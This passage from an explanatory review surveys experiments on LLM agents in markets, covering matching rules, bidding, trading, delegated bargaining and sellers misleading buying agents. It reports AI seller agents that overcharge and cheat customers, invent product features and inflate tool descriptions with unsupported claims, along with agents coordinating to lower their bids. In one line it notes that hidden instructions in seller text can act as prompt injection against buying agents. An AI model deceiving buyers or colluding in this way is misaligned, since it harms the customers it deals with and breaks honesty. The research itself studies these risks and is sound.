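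Besides deferred acceptance and the Boston rule, the researchers tested three other mechanisms:

- Random serial dictatorship draws the applicants in random order, and each gets their favourite among the places left.
- In top trading cycles, each applicant points to a favourite school and each school to its highest-priority applicant. Whenever this forms a closed loop, the applicants in it get the schools they point to, and the rest start again.
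- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) looks for applicants who displaced someone at a school and later lost the place themselves. It removes those fruitless applications and runs deferred acceptance again. This can give some students a better school, but the mechanism is no longer strategyproof.

The table shows how many applicants submitted their true rankings. For deferred acceptance and EADA, the models and the human subjects had the same instructions and similar preferences. The human figures for random serial dictatorship come from other experiments and are less comparable.

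| Mechanism | Strategyproof | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| EADA | no | 87% | about 70% |

Agents were least truthful under the Boston rule, where lying can get an agent a better place. They had worked out how to use the rule, and those that lied usually got a place they liked at least as much as the one they would have got if everyone had been truthful. Lies backfired more often under EADA, even in markets where a well-chosen lie would have helped.

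Top trading cycles is strategyproof, meaning that no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, but Gemini's agents submitted true rankings less often under it than under EADA, at rates mostly between 70 and 90%. GPT-5.2's agents were truthful more often under top trading cycles than under EADA. They also misreported more often when the researchers presented the market as hiring rather than school admission, although the rules and preferences were the same. A user's result could therefore depend on the choice of model and the description of the market, which theory treats as irrelevant.

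Mechanisms still worked better than no mechanism. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of runs in every setting. When agents negotiated in free text with randomly assigned partners, the figure was never above 60%.

Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets of agents may need stricter strategyproofness than human markets. Organizers of human markets can sometimes tolerate a loophole because few people find it, but agents may find and use it every time. The results for the Boston rule support this conclusion, but those for EADA do not yet, because agents were more truthful than people and were poor at exploiting its loopholes. They might exploit them better with reasoning switched on or with a newer model. The agents' trouble with top trading cycles suggests that designers also need rules that agents can follow easily, since strategyproofness doesn't help if participants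 fail to recognize it.

### Bidding low together

Even a strategyproof auction protects only against bidders who act alone. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied whether agents would lower their bids together, in a game with different rules from the auctions above. Two agents bid for shares of a resource, such as network capacity, and each gets a share proportional to its bid and pays what it bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of them, agent 1's profit is

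2x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the two bids. The Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.50. If both bid 0.10 instead, they still get half the resource each but pay much less. As the last row shows, each then has a reason to cheat.

| Bid of agent 1 | Bid of agent 2 | Profit of agent 1 | Profit of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.21 | 0.34 |

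Agents running on Google's Gemini Pro moved to the Nash equilibrium when their instructions mentioned only the current round. With a different prompt, they lowered their bids together over ten rounds and came close to the highest possible joint profit, but they were following a plan the researchers had given them. The prompt said that lowering both bids by the same factor would save money, and it advised the agents to signal cooperation and punish a rival that exploited it. When the prompt only set the goal of maximizing total profit over several rounds, agents changed their actions slowly and the outcome depended on where they started. Fish and colleagues obtained low bids in first-price auctions with a much weaker hint, so their result is better evidence of what agents do unprompted.

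Yao and colleagues' agents did show strategic skill once they were cooperating. In a related game where two companies choose how much to produce, the researchers made one agent's rival break the cooperation. The agent retaliated, then resumed cooperating when the rival cut its production again. Cooperation also weakened near the end of the game, as theory predicts, because little time was left for punishment. In groups of more than two, agents that saw only the total of all actions could not sustain cooperation. This agrees with the pricing experiments, in which hiding rivals' prices made high prices harder to maintain.

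### Trading with and without a known value

In financial experiments, human traders often produce bubbles, in which prices rise far above what an asset is worth and then crash. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran such an experiment with six models from 2024 or earlier and with people. The asset paid 0.40 or 1.00 per period with equal probability, while cash earned 5% interest. The asset was therefore worth as much as the amount of cash that would earn 0.70 per period:

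0.70 / 0.05 = 14

After 30 periods, the organizers bought every unit back for 14. In 19 human markets, the average price was typically about 21 away from this value. In markets of 20 identical agents, the typical distance was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 produced bubbles, with typical distances of 5 and 4, but these were much smaller than the bubbles in human markets. When all six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two of three markets, and the third had a bubble.

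A trader in that experiment could calculate the value alone, but in many markets the right price depends on what every buyer and seller privately knows. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people in a double auction can still find that price. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated his experiment with newer models in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. Eleven buyers have limits from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers have costs over the same range. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, but each trader knows only their own limit or cost.

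The table compares the first and last of five rounds. Price spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. The last column shows how much of the possible gain from trade the market achieved, which Smith's study did not report.

| Traders | Average price | Price spread | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| people (Smith) | $1.80 → $2.03 | 12% → 4% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.33 → $2.13 | 28% → 12% | 79% → 91% |
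| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.94 → $2.24 | 25% → 28% | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20% → 16% | 47% → 67% |

None of the models matched the human traders, and the smallest came closest. The main problem was haggling one cent at a time. Suppose a buyer with a limit of $3.00 sees a best bid of $1.80 and a best ask of $2.20. Accepting the ask earns 80 cents at once. Bidding $1.81 could earn up to 39 cents more, but another buyer may take the offer first. GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the one-cent step and traded only when the gap had almost closed. The round ended after 300 turns, often with only two to four trades. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have allowed more trades, but a market that needs so many turns is still slower than a human one.

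GPT-5.4's habit of holding out for a better price can be a reasonable strategy, even though all traders lose if they all do it. But after one side had made the first offer, its traders on the other side almost always opened at their own limits. This was plainly a mistake, because they would make no profit if someone accepted. They could have opened with a price that was better for them and conceded later.

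Better models have therefore not solved this problem, although they did solve the sealed-bid auctions. A likely reason is that a trader here has no formula to apply and must judge from other traders' offers when to stop waiting. But the two trading studies used different models and rules, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

These results also make cartels harder to detect. Struski and colleagues found high prices and one-cent undercutting without any messages between traders, so investigators who read these patterns as signs of collusion may be mistaken. The earlier double-auction study by Agrawal and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it compared sessions with and without messages. A regulator looking at a single real market would have to find out what price the same agents would reach without colluding, and cannot assume it would be the competitive price.

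## Who gains when agents bargain for people?

A tough agent doesn't always help the person it represents. GPT-5.4's traders, for example, lost deals by holding out for one more cent. Haggling over price only decides how the buyer and seller split the gain from a trade, and if the deal fails there is no gain to split. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore distinguishes agents that create value, agents that transfer it to the other side, and agents that destroy it through delay or by accepting a deal worse than no deal.

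### Project Deal

The most realistic test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had 100 dollars to spend. The agents then posted offers in a chat channel, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees.

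Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets were carried out, and participants did not learn which market it was until they had answered a survey. That market had 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants met afterward to exchange the goods.

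Average prices alone would not show what the better model contributed, because some Opus agents may have had better goods to sell. Anthropic therefore compared sales of the same item in different markets. A broken folding bike, for example, fetched $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The bike, its owner and the owner's instructions were the same both times, so they cannot explain the difference. Luck still could, so Anthropic analysed all 782 deals from the four markets together, using an equation of this form:

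price = a + c + 2.68 · S − 2.45 · B + chance

Here a is the usual price of the item, and c is the general price level in that market. S is 1 if the seller's agent ran on Opus and 0 if it ran on Haiku, and B is the same for the buyer's agent. Subtracting the price of one sale of an item from the price of another removes a, leaving only differences between the markets and the agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12, and the average was about $20.

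The table gives the main effects of having Opus instead of Haiku. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
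| price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, so part of the $2.68 may come from Opus agents finding keener buyers rather than bargaining better, although the owner gains either way. Opus agents' extra deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users. The all-Opus market that counted had 186 deals, fewer than the average of about 196 across the four markets, so there is no sign that better agents increased trade overall.

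### What the owners asked for and what they noticed

Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while another wrote "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and could be due to chance. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be due to chance.

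This test of instructions is weaker than the comparison of models because participants chose their own instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices exchanged books through agents, and the company then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent could identify the owner's preferred book from a pair 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar problem had appeared in Project Deal, where one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

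Other evidence suggests that instructions matter more than Project Deal found. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Alex Imas and two colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for their negotiating agents. Results varied more among these agents than among people who negotiated for themselves. Project Deal may have missed such differences because it sorted instructions only by whether they were aggressive.

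Participants in Project Deal hardly noticed which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the market where they had Opus, and 11 preferred the other. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. Fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals, where 4 means fair to both sides. An ordinary shopper would have even less chance of noticing a weak agent, because participants could compare the results of all four markets and a shopper sees only one.

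Project Deal studied a small, unusual sample of volunteers from an AI company, who traded cheap goods with colleagues and spent money they had been given. The participants had little reason to mislead each other, and nobody had used reinforcement learning to train the agents to bargain. The study also had no market in which people bargained for themselves, so it cannot show whether Haiku users would have done better without an agent.

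### Unequal agents and expensive mistakes

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3. The agents negotiated over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses, for up to 30 rounds per item. Both sides received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had a budget it was not supposed to exceed.

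The researchers used two DeepSeek-R1 agents bargaining with each other as their baseline, then replaced one with a weaker model. The table shows how the average price changed.

| Weaker model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | pays 2% more | gets 14% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pays 2% more | gets 8% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | pays 1% more | gets 7% less |

Sellers lost far more than buyers, and their loss was larger still when measured as profit. A dealer who paid $25,000 for a car and sells it for $26,000 instead of $28,000 gets 7% less money but loses two-thirds of the profit. The comparison covers only the 39 cases in which every pair of agents reached a deal, so it leaves out lost sales, which also matter. As a seller, o3 was among the best at keeping prices up, but it closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 made the most profit overall, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5.

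Agents also made mistakes that did not depend on the other agent's strength. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6%, mostly when the budget was tight. The DeepSeek models and the newer OpenAI models did so in 3% of cases or fewer. Several buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price, often after the seller had asked what they could spend and raised its offer to match. Even when they avoided these errors, agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the tightest. A weak agent may therefore exceed a poor user's budget or pay more than necessary for a rich user.

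These models are now old, and their error rates are weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five newer models, and at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal. With every model, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the less informed side got more of the gains from trade, although theory predicts that the better-informed side will do better. Informed agents may be too honest, or too eager to agree, to profit from what they know.

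### When the seller knows what the buyer needs

Information is more valuable to a seller who also decides what the buyer needs. A mechanic diagnoses a fault and sells the repair, and the customer may never learn whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play four sellers and four customers in a standard experiment on these markets.

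Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the seller can tell which. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems. The expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays away gets 1.60. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and customers must accept whatever treatment the seller chooses.

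Without any rules, a selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the high price, p. It solves half of all problems, so a visit is worth

½ · 10 − p = 5 − p

to the customer on average. Since prices are whole numbers, customers should come only if p is 3 or less. In markets that lasted a single round, sellers with no stated goal asked for about 8 and intended to cheat everyone, and all the customers stayed away.

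A liability rule, under which sellers had to solve the problem, brought every customer back. In theory, competition should then have lowered the price to 5, but sellers with no stated goal asked for about 8 for either treatment. At that price, a customer gains only 2, compared with 1.60 for staying away, while the seller earns 4 on average, so sellers took most of the large gain that liability created. Sellers still charged for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one when this earned them more. The rule was enforced automatically in the experiment, but a real customer must prove that the seller failed to do the job, which Erlei and Meub point out is often impossible.

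They did not test liability in their longer, 16-round markets. In those markets, sellers lowered their prices and most customers began to buy, but the cheating continued. The table compares these markets with an earlier experiment on people. Its last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average value of a visit when half of the problems are big.

| Sellers | Big problems left unsolved | Average price | Value of a visit |
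|---|---|---|---|
| people | 73% | 5.35 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 4.66 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximize its own payoff | 100% | 3.95 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 4.37 | 5.55 |

In the first three markets, customers should have stayed away, but the GPT-5.1 customers took account of prices and not the sellers' incentives. If the high price is 5, a seller loses 1 by giving the expensive treatment and earns 3 by charging the same for the cheap one, so nobody should expect honest service. Misleading product descriptions could make this worse, but the sellers here could profit from overcharging without them.

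Letting customers recognize sellers from earlier rounds had no clear benefit. Sellers with no stated goal cheated slightly less, while those told to maximize their own payoff cheated as much as before. Customers' total income rose from $103 to $184 with the first group of sellers and fell from $160 to $55 with the second. Prices and cheating changed too little to explain such large differences, much of which probably came from chance variation in how many customers had big problems.

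Telling sellers to be fair worked much better, but it usually eliminated their profit. The exception was a rule that let customers verify which treatment they had received. Fair sellers then earned 0.85 per round, compared with 0.54 for sellers told to maximize their own payoff. But all four sellers in a market had the same goal, so the experiment does not show whether one fair seller would survive among three selfish ones.

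### Would a good agent for everyone be enough?

In Project Deal, people with the stronger model gained money from people with the weaker one, which is some evidence that better agents could widen inequality. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inequality in whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. Inequality in the number of agents could persist even if everyone used the same model. A large company could use hundreds of agents to bargain with suppliers too small to justify a human negotiator's time, while each supplier has only one agent. Companies can also give their agents private data about the market.

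The reply is that good agents are quickly becoming cheap. The price of Dots fell from $100 to $20 a month within a few months, and Muse's basic service is free. Sharp and colleagues agree that a cheaper agent may be good enough for most everyday tasks once further improvements make little difference, though they expect inequality to continue in the most valuable uses. Most shops also post fixed prices, so a shopper's agent only has to find the right product at a good price. Where agents do haggle, a weak one may not cost a shopper much. The largest loss Zhu and colleagues found for buyers was 2%, which would be about $4 on the average agent order of $218 around Black Friday.

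A good enough agent can find a product whatever agents other people have, but in haggling, the gap between the two agents matters more than how good they are. By Anthropic's equation, two Opus agents would agree on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would, because an Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45. If every shopper gets a better agent and every merchant gets an even better one, shoppers may gain nothing from the improvement. The reply therefore holds for haggling only if the newest models eventually stop getting better prices than cheap ones.

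Equally capable agents would not guarantee good results either. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks with shared resources, such as a group food order. In all four test environments, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as teams grew, and others overrode other users' requests. A single agent might also avoid such conflicts between a buyer and a seller, but both would have to trust it with the price limits they normally hide from each other.

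*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies. One is a basic agent service for everyone, and the other is credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would help people who trade with each other more than they would help customers of a company that refuses to use a weaker agent. The paper also argues that agents could reduce the power that online platforms already have over their users. On this view, a shopper may be better off even with an agent weaker than the seller's than with no agent.

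To find out who gains, researchers would have to randomly give ordinary shoppers a free agent, a premium agent or no agent, and let them deal with real companies for several months. They would need to record prices for the same goods, failed deals and whether the purchases suited the buyers, since satisfaction surveys can miss a bad price. If shoppers with free agents did better than those without and nearly as well as those with premium ones, the optimists would be right about inequality as well as convenience. The critics would be right if premium agents kept their advantage from one generation of models to the next and mainly richer people paid for them. The study should also include repairs and financial advice, where a shopper who gets a low price may still have paid for the wrong thing, and have independent experts check what each customer needed.

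## Can sellers mislead the agents that buy?

The employees who traded bikes and snowboards through agents in Project Deal had little reason to mislead their colleagues, but a shop selling to customers' agents has more reason to mislead them. It can try to win a sale by getting a better place on the page, answering faster than its rivals, leaving out details or making false claims. Each of these tactics has worked on some models in experiments.

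### Position, badges and wording

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to measure what agents respond to. They showed the agent eight real Amazon listings for one kind of product, such as office lamps, in two rows of four, and told it to buy something that would suit a typical person. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and gave some products a badge such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". They assigned the badges at random, so any effect on sales came from the badge rather than the product.

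They analysed the choices with the same kind of formula as in the pricing game. Each listing j has a score Uⱼ, and

probability that the agent picks j = e^(Uⱼ) / (e^(U₁) + … + e^(U₈))

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to the score. Multiplying the price by k lowers the score by 1.62 · ln k. The two effects cancel when k is e^(1.06/1.62), or 1.92, so a seller who gains the badge could charge 92% more and sell as often as before. The table gives the equivalent price increase for each advantage, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

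| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| rating higher by 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" badge | −8% | −14% | −11% |

Ratings and badges usually carry some information about quality, and people respond to them too. It is harder to justify paying twice as much for a product because of its position on the page. GPT-4.1 favoured the far-left column and Claude the middle one. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Telling agents to ignore position hardly reduced its effect.

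Position matters less when products are easy to compare. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which also tested mostly older models, measured the effect of position when products differed only in price. A better position was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models that responded to price, but more than 80% for two that barely did.

Sellers can also rewrite their product descriptions to appeal to the buying agent. Allouah and colleagues had a second model do this for one product in each test, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one mousepad's share rose by 22 points.

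This is called generative engine optimization, a term Pranjal Aggarwal and five colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper. It need not mislead anyone, since a clearer description can help an agent find the right product. It can also lead to escalating competition between sellers, and Tang and colleagues cite research in which the gains shrank as more sellers adopted it.

### The first offer and the invented award

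In many markets a buyer has to ask for an offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates such a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, writes to some of them, receives offers and pays for one. The customer benefits only if the business provides everything requested, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating.

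The stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results. Agents instead favored the offer that arrived first, accepting it in 60 to 100% of cases and the third almost never, which the researchers describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smallest, at 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and accepted the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. An agent loses nothing by taking the first of three equally good offers, but if agents never wait for the others, a business gains more from answering quickly than from lowering its price.

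When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they found. They did not use the opportunity to consult far more sellers than a person could, as optimists expect agents to do.

The researchers then let some businesses lie in their descriptions. One restaurant falsely claimed a Michelin listing, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at its competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of these claims, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored most of them. GPT-4o and two small open models paid the dishonest businesses more often. Sellers can also hide instructions to the agent in their text, and some models resist this attack much better than others.

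Those lies were crude, and plausible ones are harder to resist. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models a choice between an honest listing and another for the same product with invented features added. The models chose the dishonest listing at least 80% of the time, even when it had only one invented feature. They could not check the claims, so it was reasonable to prefer the listing with more features, and better reasoning alone would not have protected them.

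### Details that take effort to find

A seller can also mislead an agent without saying anything false, if the agent doesn't look at the details. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of this with eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The models chose between packages of coffee and had to request each piece of information separately. In some sessions, each request cost a simulated 10 dollars. The table shows how often the models chose the lowest price per unit of weight.

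| Goal | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| vague | 89% | 29% |
| lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and requests were costly, the models often didn't ask how much coffee was in the package. This may have been reasonable, since it isn't worth spending 10 dollars to save one dollar on coffee, but real agents pay much less for another click. Still, the large difference in behavior between the vague and specific goals means that users can get more careful shopping by saying exactly what to compare.

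A seller's page may omit details that an agent needs. In *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), an agent had to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page gave a nightly rate and mentioned a mandatory charge, but not tax. Even after reading everything, the agent could not tell whether the stay fit the budget. It could still turn the offer down because the page stated the cancellation rule exactly. A less cautious agent might have booked the stay, and its user would have learned about the tax only afterward.

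### Ten tools and 360 questions

These experiments show that agents can be steered, but in most of them researchers wrote the misleading text. Tang and colleagues used models from 2026 to study what sellers' agents write on their own when they compete for many rounds.

The goods for sale were data tools, programs that fetch information from a website for a fee. The researchers chose ten popular tools for Amazon data and ten for Instagram data from Apify, an online store. For each platform, they picked 30 products or accounts and 12 facts about each, such as a product's price or a profile's number of followers, which gave 360 questions. Before the market opened, they ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which questions each tool could answer.

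The tools differed widely. On Amazon, the best one answered 92% of the questions and the next best 83%, while four answered none, including a database of sellers' contact details. A buyer that picked tools at random would have succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 98% for one that always picked a suitable tool.

Each tool's seller agent could rewrite the tool's description before every round after the first, and descriptions had a limit of 300 characters. The seller saw the original description, a real sample of its tool's output, all the competing descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its goal was to have its tool chosen more often in the next round. The instructions did not mention honesty or suggest exaggerating.

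The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, a buyer saw the ten descriptions in a new random order and picked one tool. All the tools cost the same. Each market lasted 20 rounds, and all ten sellers in it used the same model.

The researchers used two main measures:

unsupported claims = facts that a description promises but the seller's sample output lacks, averaged over the ten tools

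task success = questions for which the chosen tool returns the requested fact / 360

An unsupported claim is a sign of dishonesty, because the seller had contrary evidence. But a sample can lack a fact that the tool returns for other products, so Tang and colleagues also counted promised facts that a tool failed to return for more than half of the products or accounts. On Amazon, descriptions averaged 0.4 of these at the start. By the last five rounds, they averaged 0.9 to 1.6 under four of the seller models and 5.6 under the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers call this growth of claims "toolflation".

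The table shows averages for the last five rounds. A range gives the results for the two buyers.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Unsupported claims, Amazon | Choices won by the best tool, Amazon | Task success, Amazon | Task success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the vendors (first round) | 0.5 | 63% | 87–89% | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 70% | 91–92% | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 49% | 83–93% | 89–92% |
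| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 47% | 89–94% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 21% | 87–90% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 11% | 29–31% | 40% |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, task success on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than choosing at random. With the other four models, sellers exaggerated only mildly and buyers lost little or nothing. In 11 of the 16 markets with these four models, buyers did better than with the vendors' own descriptions, because the sellers had listed what their tools return and buyers could identify the good ones. The best tool still often lost customers. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best tool's share on Amazon fell by two-thirds, but the buyers went to other capable tools.

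The next table shows how the contact database, a useless tool, won customers in a market where Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions and Claude Code was the buyer.

| Round | What the description offered | Times chosen, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | sellers' contact details | 0 |
| 2 | data on sellers, stores and products | 0 |
| 4 | data on products and sellers | 10 |
| 6 | product data | 17 |
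| 8 | sellers' contact details | 0 |
| 12 | product data | 40 |
| 19 | product data | 35 |

The tool itself never changed and could not answer any of the questions. Its seller had no memory of earlier rounds but could see which descriptions were popular, and it copied them. It twice returned to an accurate description and lost all its customers each time. In the four other markets with the same buyer, the same tool ended with an accurate description and no customers.

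A small change to the instructions had a large effect on task success with Gemini's sellers. In a shorter experiment on Amazon, task success in rounds five to nine was 41% under the original instructions, 94% when the researchers told the sellers to describe only what their tools return, and 30% when they instead told the sellers that revenue depended entirely on being selected. GPT-5.6 Sol's sellers stayed close to their evidence under all three versions.

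### Why identical descriptions leave only the order

Gemini's sellers copied the most popular descriptions until most sellers promised the same facts in nearly the same words. If the sellers of all ten tools promise a product's price, rating and sales rank, a buyer that wants the sales rank has no reason to prefer one tool to another, so it takes the first on the list. Buyers chose the first tool for 61 to 79% of the questions in the markets with Gemini's sellers, and for 8 to 25% in the other markets.

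Because the order was random, every tool was equally likely to come first. A buyer that always takes the first tool therefore succeeds as often as the average tool does:

(92% + 83% + … + 0%) / 10 = 28%

A real store does not shuffle its list for every customer, so if descriptions no longer helped, the store's ranking would largely determine what agents buy. That might work well if the store ranked tools by quality, but a store can also sell the top places.

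Sellers run by four of the five models held back from exaggerating, even though it could have won them customers. Nothing in the market rewarded this restraint, and a vendor could have switched to a model that exaggerated more. Economists would expect descriptions to lose their value. Good and bad sellers both have reason to make a claim that is free to make and that nobody can check, so it doesn't help buyers tell them apart. In 1970 George Akerlof showed that this can ruin a market, because good products earn no more than bad ones.

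The experiment probably overstates the danger in one respect, because its buyers saw no reviews, remembered no earlier purchases and could not try a second tool. A real agent that got no answer from a tool could try another and avoid the first one next time. The experiment also did not test how a few exaggerating sellers would affect a market of mostly honest ones, since no market mixed the models.

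### Honesty prompts and penalties

One added sentence succeeded with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but instructions worked less well when Yang and colleagues tested four older models as merchants, using data from real product catalogues. Even with an instruction to list only genuine features, 63 to 80% of the features that the models added under competitive pressure were false. Six different wordings of the instruction did not solve the problem. The test was harsh, because one version of the competitive prompt also told merchants to "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could take to include the request for honesty. Still, a platform cannot rely on a helpful prompt, because sellers write their own agents' instructions.

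It is also unclear how well existing law would help. According to The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, false-advertising rules and similar protections assume that a person is deliberating at some point in the transaction.

A platform can at least punish sellers after customers complain. The difficulty is that it often doesn't know which complaints are justified. Yang and colleagues propose lowering a seller's reputation after each round by

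P = c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

Here r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of its customers who complain. The platform ignores complaints up to a threshold τ, because even an honest seller gets some by mistake. The parameter c sets the general severity of the penalty, and λ makes it harsher for sellers with a high reputation. Reputation recovers gradually when there is no penalty.

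In the experiments τ is about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. A seller with complaints from 6% of its customers is below τ and loses nothing. At 17.5%, the excess over τ is 0.10, and a seller with five stars (r = 1) loses 0.46c, while a seller with one star (r = 0.2) loses 0.17c. The penalty is harsher for trusted sellers because the researchers assume that customers check their claims less carefully, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. Without the harsher penalty, the most trusted sellers would lose the least by lying. The platform has to guess λ because it cannot observe how many misled customers stay silent.

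Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% without the threshold and 91 to 96% under four other kinds of penalty. Dishonest sellers lost customers as their ratings fell, which protected buyers even if the sellers went on lying.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants' models wrote. They became more honest only when a program added a note after each fall in reputation, saying that the last change to the listing had caused it and telling the merchant to reverse that change. In the version that kept reminding them, false claims fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants acted in their own interest, but they may have just obeyed the note's instruction. A real seller could also leave such a note out.

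A seller can lie just enough to stay below the threshold. Yang and colleagues calculate that a seller who did this perfectly would harm about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. Models told to try this lied far too much and lost their reputation. Relying on complaints to catch dishonest sellers fails if misled customers hardly complain more often than satisfied ones, which is likely for features that buyers cannot check even after using the product, such as whether cotton is organic.

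### Deposits behind claims

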